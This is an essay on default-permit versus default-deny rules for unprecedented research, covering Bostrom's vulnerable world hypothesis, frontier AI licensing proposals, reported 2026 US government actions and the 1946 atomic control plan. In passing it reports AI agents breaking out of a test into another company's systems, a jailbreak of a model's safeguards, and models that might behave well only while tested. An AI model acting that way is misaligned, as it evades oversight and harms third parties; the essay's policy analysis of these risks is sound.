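# Default-permit and default-deny rules for novel research under a global enforcer

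## What do the two defaults mean, and who would enforce them?

Default-permit and default-deny are rules for activities an authority has not yet examined. A default-permit rule allows research unless it falls under a listed prohibition, while a default-deny rule forbids research of a covered kind until an authority approves it, which is usually called prior approval. The terms come from computer security, and governments already use both rules. Anyone may release a new app, but a company must get a licence before selling a new drug. The choice is harder when the authority covers the whole world and the research has no precedent, because a list of prohibitions can't include dangers nobody has thought of, and reviewers have no record of similar work to consult.

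Suppose a hypothetical chemistry group wants to make a polymer that copies itself in warm salt water, using dissolved minerals as raw material, to seal cracks in undersea pipes. The polymer is not a pathogen, a toxin, an explosive or a fissile material, so it isn't on any list of dangerous things, and nobody has made anything like it. Under default-permit, the group checks the list, finds nothing and starts work right away. The authority may first hear of the polymer when the paper comes out. It can then add self-copying polymers to the list for future groups, but this group will already have made one. Under default-deny, the group files an application and waits. If the reviewers approve it, the work starts some months late. If they refuse or never answer, the work doesn't start.

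Whether either outcome is a mistake depends on what the polymer would do in the open sea, which nobody knows at the time. If it would spread without limit, letting it through is a missed danger, meaning a catastrophic project that the regime permits. If it would do little, stopping it is a false refusal. That term covers harmless projects that the regime blocks and those that researchers abandon because of the regime, for example when a group sees the application form and returns to research on ordinary glue. Both rules can produce both errors, since a list can be broad enough to catch harmless work and a reviewer can approve something lethal. But a short list is likely to produce more missed dangers, and a strict reviewer more false refusals.

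### Where the terms come from

In computing, default-deny goes back at least to 1965. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), credit it to E. Glaser and include it as "fail-safe defaults" in the eight design principles they recommend for secure systems: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A user starts with no access, and the designers specify the conditions for granting it.

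They give two main arguments for this. First, the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and an object that nobody thought about is safer locked than open. Second, a faulty mechanism for granting access tends to refuse someone who should have got in, which people notice quickly, but a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let the wrong person in, and this may go unnoticed in normal use.

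The argument about unconsidered objects carries over to research fairly well, but the argument about detection does not. A user who can't open a file usually knows what he wanted from it. If the polymer group is refused, neither it nor anyone else knows what it would have found, so a false refusal annoys the applicant but leaves no evidence that it was wrong. A catastrophic missed danger would be very hard to overlook, but it would come to light too late for anyone to fix the list.

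Thirty years later, the security engineer Marcus Ranum made the case much more bluntly in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), which ranks "default permit" first and "enumerating badness" second. His example is an early network manager who turned off three risky remote-access services, let all other traffic through, and then had to race hackers to each newly discovered hole. Listing the bad things was feasible when there were about 15 well-known ways into a network. By 2005, a typical antivirus package recognized more than 75,000 viruses, and some analysts counted between 200 and 700 new threats a month. Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs on it. Listing those and blocking everything else is much less work, and it also stops viruses that nobody has seen yet.

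Ranum anticipates the manager who protests that his network is too complicated for anyone to list what it runs. He replies by asking how someone can call himself a chief technology officer with no idea what his technology is doing. That is a reasonable reply to a manager, since an administrator knows what the system is for, but it would be a silly one to the head of a research council. Nobody can fully list the legitimate uses of research, because they include whatever people haven't discovered yet. The polymer was missing from the list of dangers, and it would be missing from any list of approved work too. Under default-deny, somebody would therefore have to read each research proposal and judge it, which takes far more work than checking a program against a list of 30.

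The proportions of good and bad also differ. By Ranum's figures, the bad programs outnumber the good ones on his machine by about 2,500 to one, but hardly anyone believes that about research projects. Default-deny for science therefore needs another argument, presumably that a single missed danger could do more harm than a great many false refusals.

### Permissionless innovation and precaution

Technology policy has had much the same dispute under other names. The permissive side calls its position permissionless innovation. In a talk on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Adam Thierer defines this as the view that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". He makes an exception where someone has a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. Otherwise the work goes ahead, and society deals with any problems that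 arise.

Thierer acknowledges that a default-permit rule puts the burden of proof on a technology's opponents, and he wants them to meet it with evidence of concrete harm, not worst-case hypotheticals. Lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection would stay in place, though they mostly act after something has gone wrong. He also argues that people learn what is safe by trial and error, which is less reassuring when an error could be catastrophic.

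The opposing position is the precautionary principle. In Thierer's description, its defenders want to hold back innovations until developers can prove that they will cause no harm. That would be default-deny with a standard of proof that hardly anything could meet. The 1998 Wingspread statement, whose wording he treats as the classic one, is much milder. It calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect. This lowers the amount of evidence an authority needs before acting, but it does not require anyone to wait for permission. An authority could follow it by adding things to a prohibited list early.

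In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer also concedes that precaution is the right default for some extreme harms, including irreversible and catastrophic ones. He gives autonomous weapons as an example because the consequences of unrestricted use are "abundantly clear". This is a good reason for listing a technology, but it doesn't help with the polymer, whose consequences aren't clear at all. He adds that precautionary rules can also miss harms that nobody anticipated. This seems right, since a reviewer who hasn't thought of a danger will approve the research.

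Existing law contains both approaches. Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, describe the permissive approach as the law's general rule and the "protective" approach as an exception, with medicines and commercial aircraft as the most elaborate cases. Under the protective approach, lawmakers define a domain, such as what counts as a drug, and a firm must then test any product within it and get authorisation before selling it. The priority is to avoid missed dangers, meaning harmful products that get through, which the paper calls Type II errors or false negatives. Authorised products can still cause harm, and Larouche and Yu cite an estimate of around 200,000 deaths a year in the EU from adverse reactions to medicines. That figure presumably includes side effects that regulators knew about and accepted, so it is not a count of regulators' mistakes.

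They also observe that firms spend heavily on lawyers and consultants to end up on the convenient side of the definition. A rule for novel research would have the same problem, probably worse. It would need a trigger, meaning a test for whether a project needs approval, and "novel" is much vaguer than "drug".

### Three choices that the labels run together

People who argue about defaults often have a whole package in mind, and the parts can come separately.

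One part of a default is the burden of proof. An approval body could require applicants to show that their work is safe, or it could be required to grant every application unless its own staff can show a danger. Both rules require prior approval, and for most projects the difference might not matter much. Work on the polymer would be refused under the first rule and approved under the second, because applicants can't show that it is safe and staff can't show that it is dangerous.

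Rule-makers must separately decide what happens if the authority does not respond in time. Suppose it has sixty days. Under default-deny, a group that hears nothing must keep waiting. Under a notification scheme, the group may start on day sixty-one, which makes the scheme a form of default-permit with a delay and a chance for the authority to object. If the authority had too few staff to review proposals, default-deny would become a ban and notification a formality, even though nobody had chosen either outcome.

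Rules also differ in the stage at which they require permission: the idea, the experiment, the publication or the deployment. The protective approach that Larouche and Yu describe requires it after an invention is made but before it spreads through society, so a company may invent a drug that it will never be allowed to sell. American security law has imposed controls much earlier, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The "born secret" provision of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 classifies all information about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever thought of it, until officials declassify it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet, but it does not apply to inventors who never seek a patent.

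For most products, a rule that applies only at the point of sale is good enough, since a bad drug can't do much harm to the public while it is still in the laboratory. That may not be true of a catastrophic project. If the polymer can get out of the beaker and spread, the experiment itself could expose the public, and a rule about sales would come too late.

### The urn of inventions and the global enforcer

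Bostrom's paper also contains an argument for an authority that could enforce such rules worldwide. He compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been various shades of grey. No one has yet drawn a black ball, which is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Once people have drawn a ball, they cannot put it back.

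Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

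"Default" has a different sense here, meaning the way the world is now and will remain if nobody changes it. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. Nor can anyone reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

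Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had turned out to be enough for a nuclear explosion. Prohibiting city-destroying bombs would then achieve very little, since destroying cities is already illegal. Governments would still lack the ability to stop people. He therefore argues that a general protection against black balls needs preventive policing, good enough to intercept practically anyone who starts preparing such an act, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. In his deliberately unpleasant illustration of the policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software classifies what they are doing in real time, and officers look into anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

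A single authority, human or artificial, with both of these powers would be a global enforcer, able to stop an activity anywhere in the world. The mandate considered here is limited to preventing catastrophe. The enforcer need not be a world government, and Bostrom allows that one dominant enough superpower would suffice in theory.

Default-deny depends heavily on the enforcer's reach. Saltzer and Schroeder have a companion principle called complete mediation, under which the system must check every access to every object. A rule of prior approval has a similar requirement, because it does nothing about a laboratory that doesn't apply and little about one that moves abroad. Bostrom points out that existing controls on access to dangerous pathogens are not coordinated globally, so bad actors could look for a laxer country. A global enforcer would remove that option, both for the reckless and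 for people whose own government had refused them by mistake.

None of this settles which rule the enforcer should use. Bostrom argues for a capacity to prevent, but he calls this one consideration among several and gives no verdict on whether the world should build it. Much of what he writes fits default-permit with a list of banned work better than default-deny. The policing he describes targets "highly illegal" acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, so someone must already have decided what is forbidden. He thinks policing and governance together would deal with most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue with science and technology. He calls a general halt to technological development "exceedingly unpromising", and says a complete halt would itself be an existential catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. Default-deny would come close to a halt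 if the authority almost never granted permission.

He does support some narrower restraints. He would discourage research on laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for weapons, and he mentions licences for amateur biotechnology as a partial measure. More generally, he wants to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He concedes that this makes no sense if each ball's colour is a complete surprise, so he supposes that the balls also differ in texture, which gives some clue to their colour before anyone draws them. A prohibited list and a panel of reviewers would both depend on such clues.

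Neither policing nor a list of known dangers would cover the case he calls Type-0. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Nobody intends harm or breaks a law. The scientists give the work ordinary scrutiny and wrongly decide that the benefits outweigh the risks. He thinks the experiments people have worried about are almost certainly safe, but points out that expert calculations can have hidden flaws. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The yield was 15 megatons because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

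Any danger from the polymer would be of this kind. Default-deny could prevent it if the reviewers saw something the chemists had missed. Bostrom says only that more caution "could help" with a Type-0 danger if the pivotal actor were the cautious one and less careful people did not then go ahead. He adds in a footnote that it is unclear whether we would want to be more cautious in general.

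## How would frontier AI licensing work, and what has the United States tried?

Governments have come closer to default-deny for frontier AI than for any other novel technology. Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones, so a developer building one is usually making something nobody has examined. Under a licensing regime, the developer would need an authority's permission to train the model, release it, or both.

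Supporters usually compare licensing with the regulation of medicines. In a debate moderated by Liron Shapira, the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out that anyone selling drugs, cars or aircraft must first satisfy independent scientists that the benefits outweigh the harms. He wants the same rule for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. The psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress in 2023 for a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Much of the academic discussion starts from *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) summarises the earlier paper's proposals as mechanisms to write and update safety standards, to show regulators what developers are doing, and to make developers comply.

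### From training run to withdrawal

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a fairly complete sequence for licensing. It starts from the reporting rules of that time and tightens them in stages until they amount to prior approval. A company that wants to train a model larger than any before it would first notify the government. Belfield sets the trigger at 10^26 arithmetic operations in the training run, a common threshold at the time and about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

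The company would next submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. This would include evidence about the model's expected capabilities, the security of the data centre and the plans for testing. Operators of nuclear power plants have to write similar documents. At first, outside assessors would only comment on the safety case. Later, a regulator would decide on it. The burden of proof would then be on the company, and the run should not go ahead unless the company could reassure the regulator that the risks were low.

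During training, auditors receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, partly to check for large secret training runs. Evaluators may also test the unfinished model. When training ends, independent bodies test it again. The regulator then authorises the release, or tells the company to run more tests, add safeguards or train the model further on different data. After release, someone monitors the model for uses and capabilities that the tests missed.

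Belfield says little about withdrawing a model from the market. Drug regulators can withdraw a drug, and an AI regulator would presumably want the same power. But that power would only work while the model ran on the developer's servers. If the developer had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), everyone who had downloaded them would still have a working copy.

Belfield wants default-deny for the largest training runs and default-permit for all others. Runs below the threshold need no notice and no safety case, although the resulting models still face tests before release. He expects the default-deny rule to affect only a few companies, once or twice a year each. That depends on his assumption that the most capable models will keep needing the most computation. He says the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms or widely distributed training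 changed this.

A reviewer at the release gate can test the model, but a reviewer at the training gate has only a plan to assess. Belfield acknowledges that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even deploying it, so he falls back on computation as a proxy. The reviewer at the training gate would be in much the same position as one reading the application for the self-copying polymer.

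### What approval adds to testing

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the medical comparison in unusual detail. It defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a firm may go ahead. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI fell short of this because it made developers report certain test results but did not make release depend on them.

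A regulator probably demands more evidence than a firm would demand of itself, so the firm runs more tests and follows the regulator's methods more closely than it otherwise would. These tests cost much more than the agency's own decision. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable firm wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug.

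This seems to me the best argument for requiring prior approval of unprecedented work, because it doesn't depend on the reviewers being clever. Under default-permit, the polymer group has no particular reason to find out how its material behaves in a large tank of seawater. An approval rule makes the group find out, at its own expense, before proceeding. But someone has to tell the group which tests would count.

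The evidence for the effect comes from mathematical models of regulation and the history of medicines. Carpenter and Ezell decline to judge whether approval is the best arrangement even for drugs.

### Why a model is not much like a drug

A drug stays the same molecule after a regulator approves it, but a company can retrain an approved AI model on new data, and other people can build software around it that lets it do more. Either change may make the model more dangerous, and it is unclear when a modified model should count as a new one. These changes also make evidence harder to accumulate. Researchers can pool results from thousands of patients who took the same pill, but a test of one version of a model might reveal little about the next.

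Drug regulators also know roughly what could go wrong. Many medicines can harm the liver, for example, and doctors have spent decades learning to detect and measure the damage. A clinical trial can produce enough cases for ordinary statistical analysis. Regulators also approve drugs based on early substitutes for survival, such as tumour growth. Nobody has established comparable indicators for an AI catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the greatest obstacle to copying the drug model.

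Under Knightian uncertainty, people can name the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Under deep ambiguity, they can't name all the events either. Red-teaming, a common form of AI testing in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, mostly covers scenarios the testers have already imagined. Similarly, stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

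A licensing body would therefore still have a list, but of tests to pass rather than banned projects. An unprecedented danger could be missing from either kind of list.

As with the polymer, an approval check at the point of sale may come too late, because someone could steal the weights of a model that had failed its tests. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, some modifications, or the operation of large data centres, which is close to what Belfield proposes.

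Regulators would also need to know what developers were doing. By 2022, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for AI laboratories. Even the FDA struggles with obligations that begin after approval. Companies promised 85 studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. An unannounced model might escape notice, although a very large training run needs a data centre and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide.

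Laboratories could also move to countries with looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules would matter much more for AI than they do for medicines, because the harm could spread across borders. But they also note that Europe, which used to regulate drugs less strictly than the United States, moved towards the stricter American system. A global enforcer would not have to wait for countries to converge in this way, but it would have no better tests than a national regulator.

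Carpenter and Ezell hope that governments can improve AI regulation through experience. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect products and remove them after they had gone on sale. Congress added general review before sale in the 1930s, after a public crisis, and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Regulators might learn similar lessons from light rules on AI. They could learn from drug disasters because those were survivable, but the paper concedes that this approach has a serious flaw for catastrophic risks, since the first severe failure may create conditions that are hard to escape.

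### What happened in 2026

The United States acquired something like a licensing system in 2026 without passing a law to create one. In April, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and released it to a limited number of companies. Anthropic said the model "found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every major operating system and web browser (quoted in Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*).

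The government had no general power to review such a model before release, but it did have voluntary agreements with AI companies. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements.

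The White House drafted an executive order to go further. An early version asked companies to submit models 90 days before public release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. According to thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, President Trump cancelled the signing because he thought the order might be too burdensome. Days later, on 2 June, he signed a revised version that shortened the period to 30 days.

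The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials sixty days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the classified process, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom developers and officials would select together. This window comes before even the partners get access, although press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release.

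Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models.

On paper, this was a weak form of default-permit. The framework gave no official the power to refuse, and developers could decline to take part. Its only trigger was advanced cyber capabilities, so it would not have covered a model with modest hacking skills and an unexpected ability to design pathogens.

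Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the company's statement that it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all customers to comply. The reported cause was a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that Amazon had brought to the government's attention. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said Fable would have to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, which could happen within a few weeks.

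OpenAI was next to limit a release. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public, saying the government had requested this. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist* describes an internal memo in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer, starting with about 20 partners. Altman had publicly praised the executive order on the day Trump signed it, but OpenAI now said that this sort of process should not "become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

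*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the framework had met its 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

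Adam Conner had already argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together created a licensing regime that was voluntary in name only. The Center is a think tank very critical of Trump, but Transformer reached a similar conclusion within days of the June directive. I think the label is mostly fair. A company that has just watched the government switch off a competitor's product will probably treat the next request as an order, although OpenAI described its decision as part of its ongoing engagement with the government.

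However, Transformer objected that the decision on Fable rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the government had used a veto without the testing requirement that is supposed to accompany it. Anthropic could not have known which further tests to run to win approval, so the main benefit of approval regulation was missing.

### Does an authority without a standard always refuse?

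Dean Ball, who had argued against Tegmark in the debate, thought this arrangement could produce only one answer. He advised the White House on AI in 2025 and joined OpenAI in June 2026, shortly before he wrote Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He says the essay does not represent OpenAI's views, but OpenAI's new model was one of the two cases he complained about.

He argues that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission, including the officials who were supposed to give it. They had no standard that would make them comfortable with a broad release. The government would therefore refuse every laboratory's request to release a model to the public until a standard existed, which would in effect have turned a voluntary review into a default-deny rule.

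Ball also doubted that a good standard would arrive soon. The administration had appointed someone with experience at two AI companies to run CAISI, then fired him within days. Much of the remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order. Even a standard published immediately might be outdated by September.

An official who approves a model without a standard to point to will get the blame if it causes serious harm, whereas a mistaken refusal rarely comes to light, so officials have an incentive to refuse.

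But the prediction was too strong. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 twelve days after the limited launch, and more than three weeks before it finished the framework, so an authority can evidently approve a model without a finished standard. This is only one case, and we don't know what persuaded the officials, so it is weak evidence that they could reliably tell safe models from dangerous ones.

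OpenAI was also an unusually powerful applicant. It claimed roughly a billion monthly users, and its chief executive could meet senior officials and publicly announced the restriction as "bad news". The model already existed, so the company and its customers knew what they were missing. Ball adds that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, and that investors were building data centres on the assumption of worldwide demand. All of this put pressure on officials to answer quickly.

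The polymer group, which has no customers, would have none of these advantages. A company asking to train a model is in between, since it has money and lobbyists but no finished product to show. I expect Ball's argument to hold much better for research approvals than for release approvals, though the only case we have is a release.

His proposed remedy would also help less with unprecedented work, because a published standard covers only dangers that its writers knew about. If a project is new enough, no relevant standard will exist, however competent and open the authority is, and its officials will be in roughly the position that Ball describes. They could still publish procedural requirements that don't depend on knowing what the danger is, such as sealed tanks, small batches and a pause for measurements before each increase in scale, so that the applicant could at least do something other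 than wait.

Ball also objects that keeping models from the public prevents people from learning how to make them safe. Anthropic had released Fable with very strict safeguards, and he thinks data from large numbers of ordinary users would have let the company relax those safeguards without losing safety. This is plausible for safeguards that annoy legitimate users, but public release works less well for discovering whether a model can help someone cause a catastrophe. A launch to 20 partners is an awkward compromise that gives developers some experience of real use while exposing fewer people to their mistakes.

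### The case for being able to say no

Few critics of the 2026 episode wanted the government to have no power. Ball grants that the security concerns were legitimate and that something had to be done. Transformer calls the June decision arbitrary, but argues that private companies should not decide what risks everyone else must bear. According to the same article, Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. In a paper published when Trump signed the order, OpenAI went further and asked for mandatory CAISI testing before release. The Decoder notes that such a rule would favour large companies and might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

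The administration reportedly asked Anthropic to hold back its models, but Anthropic released them. The argument for a blocking power is that if Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, a purely voluntary system would have left the government no other way to stop its release.

The main worry is that a government could use the power for other purposes. The Center for American Progress gives the example of an administration that secretly grants the Republican National Committee trusted-partner access before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested go ahead. Howard (2023) had warned three years earlier, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, that licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power in unsustainable ways.

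Conner proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. This wouldn't stop every abuse, but the government would have to give reasons to a judge, which is difficult if the rule it is applying is secret. A temporary block also gives officials less leverage than a licence that companies must request each time, because the developer is free to proceed unless the government acts.

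Most of the AI bills proposed in Congress in 2026 let developers proceed and give someone the authority to intervene. The most detailed is the Frontier Act, listed as H.R. 9925 in Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). Under the Act, a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The models themselves would not need a licence.

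Under the bill, a company's revenue and resources determine whether it is audited. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for a similar approach, in which the law covers large developers rather than particular models or uses. This approach avoids having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, but it would miss a small group that found a cheap way to build a dangerous system.

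Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Ignoring such an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

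In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). An earlier summary defined the banned systems partly as those that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", a definition that would leave much room for legal dispute. The bill is structurally a default-permit rule with one very broad prohibition, even though it sounds like the strictest proposal.

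| Scheme | When the government can stop a model | What falls outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belfield's proposal | Before training and again before release | Smaller training runs, until release |
| Executive Order 14409 | Never, on the text | Models below a classified cyber threshold, and developers who don't take part |
| Frontier Act | During development, if a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Depends on the company's revenue and resources |
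| AI Kill Switch Act | In an emergency | Systems that took less than $100 million of computing power, and companies with under $500 million a year in revenue from them |
| Sanders bill | At any stage, if it is superintelligence | Everything else |

Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would give the government more power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. This would be default-deny if companies needed approval before proceeding, but only a notification scheme if they could proceed unless the government intervened.

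An emergency power is suited to dangers that become visible while there is still time to respond. It would have helped against the OpenAI agents, but it might be useless against a model whose first visible failure is the catastrophe, or one whose weights are already on thousands of other people's computers.

China's mandatory alternative, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, took effect in August 2023. The measures require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose public services could shape opinion or mobilise people. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they regulate release rather than research. They target political influence more than catastrophic risk. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Conner counts among the developers of frontier models, both work under these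 rules, so compulsory review before release need not become a ban.

The latest US steps are again voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the administration in September and met officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will check their own compliance with those standards while the auditor monitors them.

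## How have global bodies been designed to control research?

A domestic licence for AI binds only the companies that one government can reach. Plans for a body with worldwide reach go back at least to 1946, when the United States proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic energy. That plan failed, and governments have not set up anything as powerful since. Several treaties require scientists to get permission, or at least to write an assessment, before they start work. These treaties differ considerably in how they treat projects they don't list and in what happens when the responsible official doesn't reply.

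### The atomic plan of 1946

In January 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked five consultants to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They finished in about seven weeks, and their work is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

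Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that it would not work for countries to renounce the bomb and let inspectors check that they were keeping their word. A uranium mine that supplies a power station looks much like one that supplies a bomb factory, so the inspectors would have to find out what the owners intended.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, do all the dangerous work itself. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could with small alterations. The three problems were getting the raw materials, turning them into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and making a weapon from it. The Authority would therefore control the world's uranium and thorium, run the enrichment plants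 and large reactors, and have a monopoly on research into atomic explosives.

Nations and their citizens could carry out safe activities themselves. An activity counted as safe if, even with little or no supervision, its operators physically could not use it to help make a bomb. The clearest case was the use of radioactive tracers in medicine. Small research reactors also counted if they ran on "denatured" fuel, which contains an additive that makes it hard to use in a weapon. A university that wanted a reactor would send its design to the Authority for approval and advice. It would then get a licence and lease the fuel, presumably through its own government. Because the Authority still owned the fuel, its staff would have a right to visit.

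The plan thus set different defaults for different parts of nuclear science. A doctor could use tracers with little involvement from the Authority, while someone building a reactor needed its prior approval. The rule for explosives was stricter than default-deny, because outsiders had no way to apply for permission.

The monopoly also made cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine was a danger signal, and nobody had to prove a motive. (Under the later Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the legality of a chemical depends largely on its purpose.)

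All of this relied on the fact that nobody could make a bomb without uranium. Barnard and colleagues admitted that if people could soon get atomic energy from clay or iron, the problem would be vastly more difficult. They thought the science was firm enough to support a system of control for the next decade or two.

Some claims in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report were too confident. It stated that people would not be able to maintain nuclear fusion on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The report's proposed controls would still have worked fairly well, because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, so its makers would still have needed uranium. Controlling a scarce material can remain effective after a new discovery if the discovery requires the same material. The self-copying polymer doesn't require a scarce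 material, since its raw materials are dissolved in the sea.

### Why the authority needed its own laboratories

Barnard and colleagues expected the line between safe and dangerous work to move, and gave denatured fuel as an example. Nobody then knew how to make an effective bomb from it without first removing the additive, but Barnard and colleagues could not rule out that somebody would learn how. Reactors that the Authority had licensed as safe would then become dangerous.

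This was their main reason for giving the Authority research of its own, including research on explosives. They thought that only the best-informed agency in the world could tell where the line should be, and that the Authority had to be the first to know if another material could be used in bombs. They also worried that a body that only forbade things would attract the sort of men who had joined the Prohibition squads. They expected scientists who were developing the technology themselves to understand what they saw in other people's laboratories.

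This handles novelty better than a longer list or a larger review panel would, and most later schemes have nothing like it. However, the enforcer then carries out the research it forbids to everyone else. That was tolerable for atomic explosives, because a single test was very unlikely to destroy the world. If the danger lies in the first experiment, as it might with the polymer, moving it to an official laboratory helps only if that laboratory is more careful. The Authority also had only one field to master. An enforcer responsible for all novel research would have to lead the world in every science at once, which seems hopeless.

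Barnard and colleagues asked how the Authority could take back an activity it had left to national governments if new discoveries showed that it was dangerous, but they gave no detailed answer. By the time of such discoveries, governments might have built dozens of reactors and come to depend on them for electricity.

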